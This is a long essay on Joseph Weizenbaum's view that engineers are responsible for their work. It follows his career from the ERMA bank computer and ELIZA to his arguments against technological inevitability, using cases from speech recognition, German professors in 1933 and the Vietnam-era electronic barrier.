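# Joseph Weizenbaum on technological inevitability and the responsibility of scientists

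## Who Weizenbaum was and how he came to question his own work

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) was a German-American computer scientist who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and wrote ELIZA, now usually called the first chatbot. From the early 1970s he was at least as well known as a critic of his own profession. He held that people who build computer systems are responsible for what those systems do, and that they cannot excuse themselves by saying that technology advances by itself or that a colleague would have done the same job. In the 1950s he had himself worked on a computer for a bank, enjoyed the work enormously, and never asked how the computer would affect anyone.

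Weizenbaum grew up in Berlin, the second son of a Jewish master furrier. When the Nazis came to power, he had to leave his grammar school for a Jewish one, where he first met the children of poor Jews from eastern Europe. *Joseph Weizenbaum 1923* (Matzat, 2009) retells two of his memories from those years. In one, his father was furious when he brought one of these boys home. In the other, he overheard his father's friends, also German Jews, agreeing that the Nazis were only after the eastern Jews and that it would all pass. Even then, this struck him as close to consent. He told these stories decades later and may have sharpened them, but they are about ordinary people ignoring harm to others, a subject he kept returning to when he wrote about scientists.

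The writer Nicholas Carr records that Weizenbaum's family left Germany in 1936 and settled in Detroit. Weizenbaum studied mathematics at Wayne State University, with a break for wartime service as a meteorologist, and stayed on as assistant to a professor who wanted a computing centre but could not afford a computer. Their small group built one themselves, designing everything from its architecture to its programming language. Programming was then "a journeyman's business", Weizenbaum said in an interview with Lee (1994), and he next went where the jobs were. One job was for Bendix Aviation, whose small G-15 computer he remembered as very cleverly designed but "impossible to program". He wrote the software that made it usable.

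### The Bank of America computer

In 1955 or 1956 he joined General Electric to work on ERMA (Electronic Recording Machine, Accounting), a system for the Bank of America, then the largest bank in the United States. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had already built and tested a prototype at the bank's expense, and General Electric had to turn it into a product. According to Trotter's *ERMA*, a General Electric paper on the project, the order was for 36 systems, at a total of $30 million, to do the bookkeeping for two million checking accounts.

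Checks were awkward to feed into a computer. Punch cards, the usual input of the day, were all the same size and stayed flat, but checks came in various sizes, and some had been crumpled in a customer's pocket. Trotter explained that existing large computers were no use even as a starting point, because the bank had to keep up with a huge volume of entries that might arrive in any order.

The engineers put the account number on the front of the check in magnetic ink, in characters that both a clerk and a machine could read. ERMA read 1,000 of these characters a second, according to SRI's *A system to provide automated handling of personal checking accounts*. A high-speed sorter handled the paper, and a computer posted most transactions in large batches and urgent ones, such as very large sums, immediately. Weizenbaum worked on the software. According to the Computer History Museum's *ERMA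 can do it*, his team had to keep balances accurate across millions of transactions a day. When ERMA went into operation in September 1959, it could service 50,000 accounts a day. If that figure is per machine, 36 machines could service 1.8 million accounts a day, most of the bank's checking business.

ben-Aaron (1985), in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, an interview for the MIT newspaper *The Tech*, asked him whether he had worried about social effects while he was designing the system. "Not in the slightest," he answered. He talked about the crumpled checks and the other hard technical problems, and said that attacking them had been "a whale of a lot of fun". That he might be helping with something whose side effects he would come to regret "never occurred to me". (He may have taken a little too much of the puzzle for himself here. SRI went on advising General Electric on paper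 handling and character reading, as SMECC's *SRI ERMA HISTORY* records. But the pleasure was certainly his.)

The side effect he had in mind was that the computer spared banks from having to reorganise, rather than a more usual one such as clerks losing their jobs. Around 1960 the population was growing fast and people were writing many more checks, so the banks could not go on as they were. Without a computer, he reasoned, they might have had to decentralise or split their business up by region in some way, which he called a "social invention". The computer came along "just in time" to make this unnecessary, so the banks stayed organised much as before, and power stayed where it was or became more entrenched. Banking seemed to have gone through a revolution, but he thought little had changed underneath. He therefore judged that the computer had been "a fundamentally conservative force" from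 the beginning.

Weizenbaum expected the same thing to happen in schools. If children cannot read, people can ask why, and might find that the children come to school hungry or that half the science and mathematics teachers are underqualified. He thought people would instead flood the schools with computers and feel that they were doing something.

The banking story is weak as history because it rests on a guess about what would have happened without the machine. Weizenbaum hedged it himself, saying the banks "might have had to" decentralise, and he named no bank that was planning to. A bank with too many checks could also have hired more clerks, or charged customers more for each check, and stayed as centralised as it was. Nor is it obvious that customers would have been better off if Bank of America had been split up. The story still supports the weaker claim that there was more than one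 way to cope with the checks, that the machine's success decided which one was used, and that at least one of the people who made it succeed did not notice there was a choice.

Weizenbaum spent the rest of his career criticizing the kind of engineer he had been in 1956. He had been a good engineer absorbed in a hard problem, "totally wrapped up in my identity as a professional", as he told ben-Aaron. A rule against building things he believed to be harmful would not have stopped him, because he did not believe ERMA was harmful. He would have needed a more demanding rule that required him to find out whether it was.

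### ELIZA and the book of 1976

Weizenbaum's publications on programming languages brought him to MIT in 1963, initially as a visiting professor. There he wrote ELIZA, a program that picked a keyword out of the user's input and rearranged the sentence by a fixed rule. A remark beginning "I am", for example, came back as a question beginning "How long have you been". Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary knew it was a program, but still asked him to leave the room while she used it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, he was even more alarmed that professionals took it for the beginning of computerised psychiatry.

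People usually date his change of mind from this shock, and he encouraged the idea, writing in 1976 that ELIZA had taught him how easily a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". But at a RAND Corporation symposium in 1965, before he had published ELIZA, he was already calling computers "potentially dangerous instruments" and telling computer professionals that they must learn to say "I will not do this". He also gave ben-Aaron an account that didn't mention the chatbot. In that account, his views changed over about ten years at MIT, during the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War, while the conduct of German academics under Hitler weighed on him. The two accounts are compatible, but the political one explains more of what he later wrote about responsibility, since a secretary's attachment to a program doesn't easily lead to the view that engineers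 should refuse military work.

*On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) was an early statement of his criticism, and the book *Computer Power and Human Reason* followed in 1976. Much of the book explains to a general reader how computers work and what programmers are like. Its thesis is that there are things computers ought not to do, whether or not anyone can make them do so. He thought deciding what those things are takes wisdom, and nobody knows how to make a computer wise. Matzat reads the book's portrait of the compulsive programmer as Weizenbaum's model for any scientist or technician who sees only the problem in front of him. The portrait also seems to fit the young man with the crumpled checks.

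The last chapter argues against what Weizenbaum called the imperialism of instrumental reason. Instrumental reason is reasoning only about how to reach a goal, without asking whether the goal is right. Everybody needs it, and ERMA required a lot of it, for example to work out how to read a number off a creased piece of paper and how to post entries that come in any order. It becomes a problem when it is the only kind of reasoning left. Technical skill with magnetic ink can't settle whether one institution should go on running two million accounts from the centre.

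### What would happen anyway, and what that excuses

An engineer who believes the goals were never up to him can feel comfortable not questioning them. Weizenbaum called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". The myth contains two ideas that need different answers.

Weizenbaum tended to treat the claim that a technology is inevitable, whatever any person or group decides, as one with the moral argument that doing harmful work is excusable because someone else would do it if you did not. In *The Tech* he said that people excuse themselves by calling science and technology autonomous, that this is "profoundly false", and that it leads them to the position "if I don't do it, someone else will". But a person can easily accept the moral argument without believing that the technology is inevitable, and his own work on a bank computer is a good example.

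When ERMA was ready for production, 24 companies were interested in bidding for the job, according to SRI's *Banking automation*. If General Electric had declined, another firm would very probably have taken the contract. If Weizenbaum had declined, General Electric would have found another programmer. So as a prediction "someone else will" was about as safe as such predictions get. Yet it does not follow that ERMA had to exist. The Bank of America had paid for the research and could have stopped paying, or could have reorganised itself in the way he imagined. Each engineer was replaceable in a project that its sponsor could still have called off. (A defender of inevitability would move up a level at this point, and say that every large bank faced the same flood of checks and one of them was bound to automate. That is harder to refute, and Weizenbaum's story about a single bank does not refute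 it.)

Showing that a technology is not inevitable does not, on its own, answer the engineer who says that he personally makes no difference. Weizenbaum had a separate reply to him: taken as an ethical principle, "someone else will" is a license to do anything, because people will be murdered whether or not I murder them. Weizenbaum thus accepted that someone else would do the work but denied that this excused doing it. His argument is stronger for murder, which is wrong whoever else is doing it, than for a bank computer. Any harm from the computer was a slow and diffuse effect of many people's work, and it seems at least relevant to ask whether one man's refusal would have prevented any of it.

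### Mumford and the older critics

Little of the general criticism was new in 1976, as Weizenbaum acknowledged. Near the beginning of the book he lists earlier writers who had worried about the march of science and technology, among them the philosopher Hannah Arendt, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul and Lewis Mumford, the American critic of cities and machines. Mumford, who mattered most to him, had described modern society in the two volumes of *The Myth of the Machine* as a "megamachine", a vast organisation with human beings for parts and the computer at its centre. People put up with it, in Mumford's account, because they were bribed with a share of the goods. Mumford read Weizenbaum's whole manuscript and persuaded him that it can matter when a member of the scientific establishment repeats what "humanists have been shouting for ages".

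Only Weizenbaum's side of his correspondence with Mumford survives. It shows what he took from the friendship, but we mostly have to guess what Mumford said. In November 1973 Weizenbaum's book frightened him as having to perform surgery would frighten a layman. A year later he was relieved that graduate students in artificial intelligence had read the draft and agreed that its questions belonged on the agenda. In March 1976 he reported a conversation with John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field. McCarthy disliked the book and accused him of having learned his writing style from Mumford, and could not understand why this seemed to please him so much.

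The next month he wrote about a conference where he had spoken against technological inevitability and the historian Melvin Kranzberg had attacked Mumford as an enemy of technology and a determinist. Weizenbaum thought Kranzberg was playing "a very neat trick" by attributing every good that comes of technology to its essence and every evil to human weakness. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't answer the charge of determinism. Mumford had written in 1964 that "once one opts for the system no further choice remains", which seems to say that technology becomes inevitable after that first choice. Weizenbaum defended him by saying that he had spent his life looking for other kinds of technology. Mumford's sentence also leaves the first choice open, and engineers take part in that choice when they decide what to design.

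Weizenbaum's correspondence shows that he had predecessors and a mentor, although people who write about him often portray him as a lone prophet. Some of the critics he had drawn on, including Ellul, later cited him. Colleagues thanked him for saying what they also thought but, in his words, "have not uttered publicly". He was still lonely, and by 1978 he was telling Mumford that the world was getting worse exponentially while his own efforts could grow only linearly. His main addition to the older criticism was an insider's perspective, since he had helped to program a piece of the megamachine that Mumford had described from outside.

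Weizenbaum has readers again in 2026, sixty years after ELIZA and fifty after his book. MIT Press has published *Inventing ELIZA*. In November, MIT News' *The very first AI chatbot was released in 1966* described it as a new book by Janet H. Murray, but Murray wrote the foreword, and Gleick lists eight other people as its authors in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*. Michael Hiltzik, whose *Los Angeles Times* column prompted the MIT News piece, argued that Weizenbaum's alarm matters more now because "the technological elite" has so much more power than in his day.

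## Speech recognition and the argument that someone else will build it

Weizenbaum ended his 1972 article in *Science* by asking what a computer scientist should refuse to work on. One of his examples was speech recognition, software that turns spoken words into text or commands. It barely worked then and had harmed nobody. A researcher deciding whether to help build it had only guesses about its uses and the thought that others would build it anyway.

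Weizenbaum first argued that computer scientists should claim less for computers. He thought most of the harm computers might do would come from powers that people wrongly credited them with, and that the public got its ideas of those powers from the profession and the press. He also wanted computer scientists to remember that a small mistake can have large consequences. In September 1971 a programming error destroyed 117 weather balloons at once, and a similar error in a military command system could launch nuclear missiles. He concluded that computer scientists should limit the work they take on as well as the advice they give.

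He then turned to the feeling that such limits are pointless. He held that everyone is responsible for what they do, but that this is hard to accept when decisions seem to rest with "distant and anonymous forces". A researcher extrapolates from existing large systems to larger ones and assumes they are coming. Weizenbaum asked whether anyone except governments and very large corporations could use gigantic computer systems and networks, and whether these institutions would use them mainly for "antihuman purposes". He also asked whether speech recognition would be used mainly to spy on private communications.

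Weizenbaum wrote that to answer that speech recognition systems are inevitable "is to surrender one's humanity". He argued that anyone who gives that answer must either be convinced that society has already lost control of its technology or hold "the thoroughly immoral position" that someone else will do it if he doesn't. He said only that the systems might be evil, not that they necessarily were, but he held that people who claim autonomy and dignity cannot accept that the systems are inevitable, and that the individual computer scientist "can and must decide".

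There is a third possibility, though. A researcher can simply forecast, as Weizenbaum might have done about the ERMA contract, that somebody else will do the work, and neither despair of society nor join in. Weizenbaum had a better point when he called the idea that technology decides for itself a "self-fulfilling dream". If every capable engineer believes that refusing is useless, nobody refuses, and each of them really is easy to replace. (This does not help the engineer who has to decide this week, surrounded by colleagues who already believe it.)

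### Work that he wanted people to avoid

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum called the myth of inevitability a tranquilizer and said it relieves everyone who truly believes in it of responsibility. He answered that "in fact, there are actors". People propose each project, pay for it and write the program.

The book also describes computer applications that he thought these people should turn down. He called some obscene because the very idea ought to disgust any civilised person. His example was a proposal to connect an animal's visual system and brain to computers. He put in the same class any plan to let a computer take over a role that needs "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". He also urged great caution about applications with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". He thought these people should drop such an application if it met no pressing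 human need, or only a need that could readily be met in another way. His example was speech recognition, as Downes notes in a short commentary.

Weizenbaum's worry about irreversibility came from watching computer systems age. In 1972 he observed that nobody liked the operating systems of certain large computers, but they couldn't be removed because too many people depended on them. Carr, in *Eliza's world*, quotes the book's more general warning that a computer becomes indispensable to any structure that people have thoroughly built it into. People can therefore become unable to remove a technology they never had to introduce, so objections need to come early, when people know least about it.

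In the book, Weizenbaum argues against speech recognition by looking at who was funding it and who would use it. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was paying for the main American projects. Their supporters said that doctors could dictate notes to the machines, and Weizenbaum replied that even a large hospital might not be able to afford one. The Navy hoped to control ships by voice. Speech recognition would also make it much cheaper for governments to monitor telephones, since a person would no longer have to listen to every tapped call. A lecture slide from the University of St Andrews, *And finally …*, condenses these points into a few lines and adds "Sorry Joe, AI is out there…". That is a natural retort, but a technology's arrival doesn't prove that it was inevitable or that its makers were right.

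Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, raised a more careful objection in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He pointed out that "almost anything interesting enough to be applied in the next century" would have unforeseeable side effects or could serve to attack life. He left out Weizenbaum's exception for pressing needs, which would allow a good deal of research on energy and medicine. But the exception makes the rule depend on a forecast of benefits, which a researcher can get as wrong as a forecast of harms.

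Weizenbaum granted that his criteria bound only himself, and asked others to consult their own inner voice. This did not reassure Buchanan, since nobody knows what another person will judge to be right. He was also troubled that Weizenbaum asked why anyone should have to explain an objection to research on recombinant DNA (genes spliced from different organisms). Buchanan argued that the public and its legislators cannot make informed decisions if scientists give no reasons for halting or continuing their work. This seems right, and it is awkward for Weizenbaum, who had complained that nobody could question the systems in the Pentagon.

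### What one refusal changes

An engineer may agree that a project is harmful but argue that someone else will do it anyway. Weizenbaum had earlier answered this argument with the example of murder, and in 1986 he used a lesser crime, robbing a sleeping drunk. If the first passer-by leaves the money, the next may well take it. Hardly anyone thinks this excuses the first for taking it, even if the drunk ends up just as poor either way, so people evidently don't judge an act only by the difference it makes.

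But suppose a passer-by sees a gang of thieves coming, takes the drunk's money before they can, and gives half of it back in the morning. The drunk is better off, and it is much less clear that the passer-by did wrong. An engineer who says "I will do this more safely than the person they would hire instead" is claiming to be like the passer-by, and Weizenbaum's reply does not address that claim.

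The British philosopher Bernard Williams described such a case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George, a chemist in poor health with small children, cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague isn't keen on them either, but says that if George declines, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will push the research along faster. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, has to tell George to accept. Williams thought this reasoning missed our special responsibility for what we ourselves do, as opposed to what others do, and wrongly treated our deepest commitments as one more item in a sum. Weizenbaum came close to this view when he ended the 1972 article by replacing the question "what shall I do?" with "what shall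 I be?".

It is also a little odd that George would reduce the harm by being worse at the job than his rival. He would work with less zeal, and a laboratory might not employ him for long.

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the difference any one bandit makes, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each person must count his share of the total harm, however small. This addresses the engineer who says his part in a big system is tiny, but not the one who says he is replaceable, because a bandit who stays home doesn't reduce the theft if another takes his place. Glover also discussed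 a principle he found in Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world but not through me. This principle does apply to the replaceable engineer, but accepting it means caring who does the harm even when the victims are no better off.

In an invented example, an engineer expects a project to do 1,000 units of harm if she joins. If she refuses, there is a 90% chance that the employer will replace her with someone just like her, and otherwise the project dies. Her refusal lowers the expected harm by a tenth, to 900, even though she is very probably replaceable. If finding the replacement also takes six months out of the project's ten-year useful life, the expected harm falls another 5%, to 855. But if the replacement is more reckless and would do 1,200 units of harm, the expected harm after her refusal is 0.9 × 1,200 = 1,080, or 1,026 with the delay, so refusing makes things slightly worse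 in both cases.

Leaving delay aside, an engineer's refusal reduces the expected harm only if p × r is less than 1, where p is the chance that she is replaced and r is the harm her replacement would do divided by the harm she would have done. At p = 0.9, refusing backfires if the replacement would do over about 11% more harm than she would. At p = 0.99, just over 1% more is enough. For ERMA, p was presumably very high. The more replaceable she is, the more her decision depends on comparing herself with a stranger. Most engineers probably believe they are more careful than the next candidate, and some of them must be wrong.

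### Whether speech recognition had to come

All this takes p as given. Whether a whole technology would have arrived anyway is a historical question, which the political theorist Langdon Winner, among others, studied. *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) traced the fear of technology out of control through political thought. Winner took the fear more seriously than Weizenbaum did, but he did not believe that machines literally run history. He argued that people adopt a technique for a limited purpose and then adjust their purposes to suit what the technique requires. In a 1980 essay, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, he added that a society has the most freedom to choose when it first introduces a technology, and loses much of that freedom once equipment and habits are in place.

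The historian David Noble gave an example in *Forces of Production* (1984). After the Second World War, engineers at General Electric built machine tools that recorded a skilled machinist's movements on tape and repeated them. Industry mostly adopted numerical control instead, in which programmers write the instructions away from the shop floor. The US Air Force had paid MIT to develop it, and Noble argued that managers liked it partly because it took control away from the machinists. Some form of automatic machine tool may have been inevitable, but more than one form was possible.

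Speech recognition has a similar history. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, published a scathing letter about the field, and Bell Labs stopped funding the work until after he left in 1971. His reasons were scientific rather than moral, but he did what Weizenbaum said an individual could do. ARPA ran a five-year programme from 1971 and then let it lapse, although one of its systems had met the target of understanding a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Neither decision stopped the field. IBM had started its own project, Japanese and Soviet researchers were publishing methods, and Bell Labs came back. By the mid-1970s one laboratory or sponsor could probably have delayed speech recognition by a few years at most. To prevent it would have taken an agreement among institutions in several countries. (That was not unthinkable. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary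 halt to some recombinant DNA experiments, and their colleagues largely observed it until a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety rules the next year.)

In a 1987 debate with Weizenbaum in Der Spiegel, the German computer scientist Klaus Haefner called the computerisation of everyday life a step in the evolution of humanity, continuous with the first genes. Weizenbaum answered that not everything that exists must develop from older forms. Haefner also admitted that he did not know exactly where evolution would go, so his argument can hardly show that any particular machine is inevitable.

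Weizenbaum correctly predicted that speech recognition would be used for spying, but he missed nearly all its other important uses. Dictation software for personal computers was on sale by the late 1990s. Apple's assistant Siri, which came to the iPhone in 2011, grew out of work at SRI, the institute that had built the ERMA prototype. Deaf people read automatic captions, and people who cannot use a keyboard write by speaking. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a free speech recogniser that runs on an ordinary laptop, so a technology that a hospital might not have been able to afford now costs nothing. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which Dan Froomkin reported on for *The Intercept* in 2015, describe how the US National Security Agency (NSA) had for years been turning phone calls into searchable text. Some American prisons scan inmates' calls in the same way. It is hard to say whether spying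 is the main use, since the agencies don't publish how much they listen to, but it is plainly not the only important one.

Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prize-winning geneticist at Stanford, made a better forecast in a review he sent to the *New York Times* in 1976. He wrote that machines able to interpret speech might make large-scale wiretapping "irresistible", and might also free millions of office workers from transcribing other people's words (Lederberg, 1976). Both happened. He did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in deciding which innovations are dangerous, and he thought society needed warning of both possibilities so that its institutions could adapt. Lederberg also noticed that Weizenbaum attributed the migration of Black Americans to the cities to the mechanical cotton-picker, which is an example of the technological determinism Weizenbaum was arguing against.

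In a hostile review, *An Unreasonable Book* (1976), John McCarthy correctly predicted that the cost of speech recognition would fall once the programs worked, and that household uses of computers might depend on it. He also accused Weizenbaum of claiming that the Defense Department funded the research in order to snoop on telephone calls. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum denied having said so. He had written that the sponsor saw the project as a step toward "a fully automated battlefield", and had added his own opinion that governments would use the result for snooping once they had it. As evidence he cited a 1975 newspaper report that the NSA was already intercepting virtually all cable, telex and other non-telephone messages leaving the United States and sorting them by computer. He thought only technical limits had kept the agency from doing the same with telephone calls.

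The Snowden documents support him on this point, and the distinction matters to anyone asking about end use. McCarthy defended the motives of the officials who approved the research, but a technology can be used in ways its sponsors never intended. The rest of the quarrel was less useful. McCarthy attributed the book to "new left" politics, and Weizenbaum compared this to calling people "commies". When McCarthy reviewed the book a second time, for physicists, Greenberger (1977) protested in *Book-review complaint* that choosing one of the book's targets as reviewer was "letting the wolf tend the sheep".

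### The race with Japan

In 1983 the "someone else" was Japan. Its Ministry of International Trade and Industry and its big electronics firms had begun a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that would reason and understand speech. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* that the United States must answer with an effort on the scale of the moon landing or face "the end, the wimpish end, of the American century".

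Weizenbaum reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books and asked whether there were "really no choices other than that 'we' win or lose". He noted that its authors promised compelling reasons for the project besides defence but, over forty pages, gave none. He also noted that Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies that sold artificial intelligence software. He wrote that students in AI laboratories should decide what to do with their talents without being "befuddled by euphemisms", because the end use of their research would very probably be military. He expected the Japanese to produce some remarkable hardware but "nothing radically in advance of American designs". He was right, and the project wound down in the early 1990s without threatening the American computer industry. An engineer who had joined the American effort because Japan would otherwise get there first would have been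 relying on a bad forecast by people who stood to gain from it.

The letters that Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Weizenbaum exchanged that December were mostly sarcastic. Feigenbaum and McCorduck called him "the Torquemada of computing" and suggested replacing the computer with "reading and writing" in every passage he had quoted, since much of the world's wickedness depends on the written word too. The joke had a serious point, which Weizenbaum didn't answer. They also said that the "geriatric robot" in their book, which would listen tirelessly to old people's stories, was only satire. Weizenbaum replied that even the machines they invented as a joke "can (and will) be created". In 2022 New York State began giving companion robots to lonely older people. Weizenbaum had made a good inevitability claim of his own, but he did not think it excused anyone who built such a machine.

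AI companies still use the same reasoning in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and regards AI as potentially very dangerous, argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. This resembles the case for George taking the job, except that Anthropic hopes to do the job well. Each company that argues this way has to assume that it is more careful than whoever would take its place. On 30 November, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a laboratory show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They treated "someone else will" as a problem that an agreement could change. In the invented example, such an agreement, if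 it held, would lower p for every laboratory at once, which no single refusal can do. It would hold only if the laboratories could check on one another, and the measure OpenAI suggested, how well a model predicts text, may not be reliable enough for that. A few days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but warned in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure is easy to game.

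## German academics under Hitler and American scientists in the Vietnam War

Weizenbaum held people responsible for more than the things they built. He thought that a professor who carried on with harmless work while his university did harm had also made a choice, as professors had in German universities under Hitler. The behaviour of German academics "weighed on me very heavily", he told ben-Aaron in 1985, and as a native of Germany he could not sit by and watch MIT behave in the same way. He used the German example to reject the excuse that a missile was none of a professor's business. That is the only excuse open to a professor of French literature, who can't argue that someone else would have designed the missile because he never designed one himself.

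In a 1990 lecture in Austria, *Künstliche Intelligenz als Endlösung der Menschenfrage* ("Artificial intelligence as the final solution to the human question"), Weizenbaum also blamed the universities for what they taught. He said that most of the people who directed the mass murder had studied at German universities, and that Josef Mengele, the Auschwitz doctor, had studied at Frankfurt. He concluded that universities had been leaving something out and still were. He was right about their education. More than half of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews held doctorates. But senior German officials usually had degrees, so this shows that a university education did not stop them, not that it made them worse.

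### What German professors did in 1933

In April 1933 a new civil service law let the government dismiss Jews and political opponents from state jobs, including university posts. The economist Fabian Waldinger counted more than 1,000 academics who lost their positions, among them about one in seven physicists and nearly one in five mathematicians. The law at first exempted front-line veterans, so the physicist James Franck could have stayed at Göttingen. He resigned in public protest, and within days 42 of his colleagues signed a statement condemning him for helping foreign propaganda.

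That summer the chemist Otto Hahn suggested to Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory and head of Germany's main research society, that a group of well-known professors protest together. Hahn later recalled Planck answering that if thirty came forward today, a hundred and fifty would speak against them tomorrow, because they wanted the posts.

Planck was applying the "someone else will" argument to protest. His forecast was plausible, given what had just happened at Göttingen, and in November some 900 academics signed a vow of allegiance to Hitler. But thirty famous professors never came forward, so nobody found out what they could have done. Planck and Hahn did defy the government on a smaller matter in January 1935, when they held a memorial meeting for Fritz Haber, a chemist of Jewish origin who had died in exile. The education ministry had forbidden university professors to attend,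 and Hahn read out the speech of a colleague who had to stay away. The hall was full, and both men kept their positions.

In June 1933 the ministry offered Otto Krayer, a 33-year-old pharmacologist in Berlin, the chair at Düsseldorf from which it had removed Philipp Ellinger, who was Jewish. Krayer, acting alone, refused. He could have pleaded other commitments, but he wrote that he considered the exclusion of Jewish scientists an injustice and would rather give up the post than let his silence create a false impression of his views. Within a week the ministry barred him from German universities and state libraries. He left for London at the end of the year, then worked in Beirut, and from 1937 taught at Harvard, where he became head of his department.

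Krayer did not get Ellinger his chair back, and he can hardly have expected to. Judged by the argument that someone else would have taken the job anyway, his refusal achieved almost nothing, yet few people would say that he should have taken it. His case also shows that a non-Jewish scientist who spoke up in the summer of 1933 was risking his career more than his life. By 1943 the risk was much greater, and that year the Nazis executed Kurt Huber, a professor in Munich, for helping the student resistance group White Rose.

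In the 1985 interview, Weizenbaum spoke only of "German academics" and did not name Planck, Hahn or Krayer. Their cases mostly support him. Many professors went along with the dismissals, and at least one man did not, though he had a great deal to lose.

### MIT during the war

Weizenbaum took part in the civil rights movement, and according to *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence* he became active in the peace movement during the Vietnam War and remained so afterwards. At Klagenfurt he mentioned with pride that the police had once arrested him, but did not say when or why. He also recalled that his eldest daughter, then a student of nineteenth-century French women's writing, phoned him in distress during the protests. She asked what right she had to sit in a library when people ought to be on the streets. He told her to join the protesters, but to remember that they were fighting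 for a reasonable world and that the books in the library were part of what made it reasonable.

Weizenbaum left less of a record of what he did in those years than of what he thought scientists should do. His own position was also somewhat uncomfortable because, as Matzat notes, he worked on Project MAC, MIT's large Defense Department-funded effort to let many people share one computer.

At Klagenfurt, Weizenbaum cited certain weapons that people at MIT had developed for Vietnam as work that anyone should refuse. A listener had asked what standard a scientist could use, given that research usually starts harmlessly. Weizenbaum answered that nobody can say exactly when day ends in Klagenfurt, but everyone knows that midnight is night. He considered the weapons just as clear a case, one that anyone could recognize without an ethicist. Another listener objected that by the time it gets dark,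 a project is nearly finished and has its own momentum. Weizenbaum replied that this was then the latest point at which to stop. He said he knew several professors at Harvard and MIT who had broken off research because it could have served the war.

The comparison with midnight works well for a bomb that a customer is waiting for, but it helps much less with Project MAC, which had military funding and many civilian uses.

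Dissent at MIT was often open. On 3 and 4 March 1969, scientists and students there held two days of talks on the uses of research, and the university's own press published the record as *March 4* (Allen, 1970). It is hard to imagine a German university press publishing such a record in 1934. But MIT did punish at least one protester. *Readings and photos from the student uprising at Chomsky’s university, MIT, 1967-1972* describes how students broke down the door of the MIT president's office after the university expelled Michael Albert, the antiwar president of the student body.

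### The electronic barrier

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum wrote about scientists who disliked the bombing of Vietnam. According to a University of St Andrews lecture slide of the same title, which condenses his account, they did not feel strongly enough to oppose the bombing on moral grounds, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines as an alternative.

Some of these scientists belonged to Jason, a group of academics, mostly physicists, who spent their summers working on problems for the Pentagon. The others were colleagues from Harvard, MIT and nearby institutions. Seymour Deitchman, who worked at the institute that ran Jason, writes in *An Insider's Account* that Jason's members were troubled in early 1966 by the seemingly endless bombing of North Vietnam and doubted that it was accomplishing anything. They hoped to find a way out of the stalemate. The Harvard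 chemist George Kistiakowsky, a former White House science adviser, helped them approach Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, who welcomed a study. Carl Kaysen, who also lobbied McNamara, remembered the study's purpose as "finding more effective ways than bombing" in a memoir quoted by the blog bfeldman68 (2008).

The scientists met that summer, some of them at a girls' school in Wellesley, near Boston. They concluded that the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South. They proposed replacing it with a barrier across the supply routes through Laos. Aircraft would scatter sensors and "Gravel" mines, small cloth-covered explosives that could maim a foot. The sensors would pick up the sound of trucks and people, and patrol planes would relay the signals so that bombers could attack. According to the Pentagon Papers, the Defense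 Department's secret history of the war, the plan called for 20 million Gravel mines a month and would cost about $800 million a year to run.

On 30 August six men presented the report to McNamara, according to a passage from Ann Finkbeiner's book *The Jasons* on bfeldman68. Among them were Kistiakowsky and two MIT professors, Jerrold Zacharias and Jerome Wiesner, who was president of MIT by the time Weizenbaum's book came out. According to another history quoted by bfeldman68 (2018), the Jasons pressed for a follow-on contract and a full-time task force. On 15 September McNamara put General Alfred Starbird in charge of building the barrier.

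In October McNamara told President Johnson that the bombing had neither affected infiltration nor broken Hanoi's morale. He proposed spending about $1 billion on a barrier as an alternative, but this plan also included bombing. *Igloo White*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes his memo as saying that the part in Laos would consist of air-laid mines and "bombing attacks pinpointed by air-laid acoustic sensors". McNamara announced the barrier in September 1967. Brush, in *The Story Behind the McNamara Line*, concludes that sophisticated technology was not enough to make a barrier work. The military gave up most of the ground section in 1968, but the air section, called Igloo White, ran until the end of American involvement. The bombing of the North still continued until late 1968, and the bombing of Laos grew heavier. By 1971 the Air Force was claiming to have destroyed more trucks in a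 year than American diplomats believed North Vietnam owned.

Weizenbaum thought that the scientists had gone wrong before they designed anything. They objected only that the bombing didn't work, so a weapon that worked would fully answer their objection. Had they said that it was wrong to kill villagers in this way, nobody would have needed a substitute. This is instrumental reason in his sense, since they improved the means and left the war's purpose to the people running it. He attributed this to "psychological distance", his term for the gap between a person's picture of an act and its effect on the people it harms. A report, for example, describes a Gravel mine only as "area denial".

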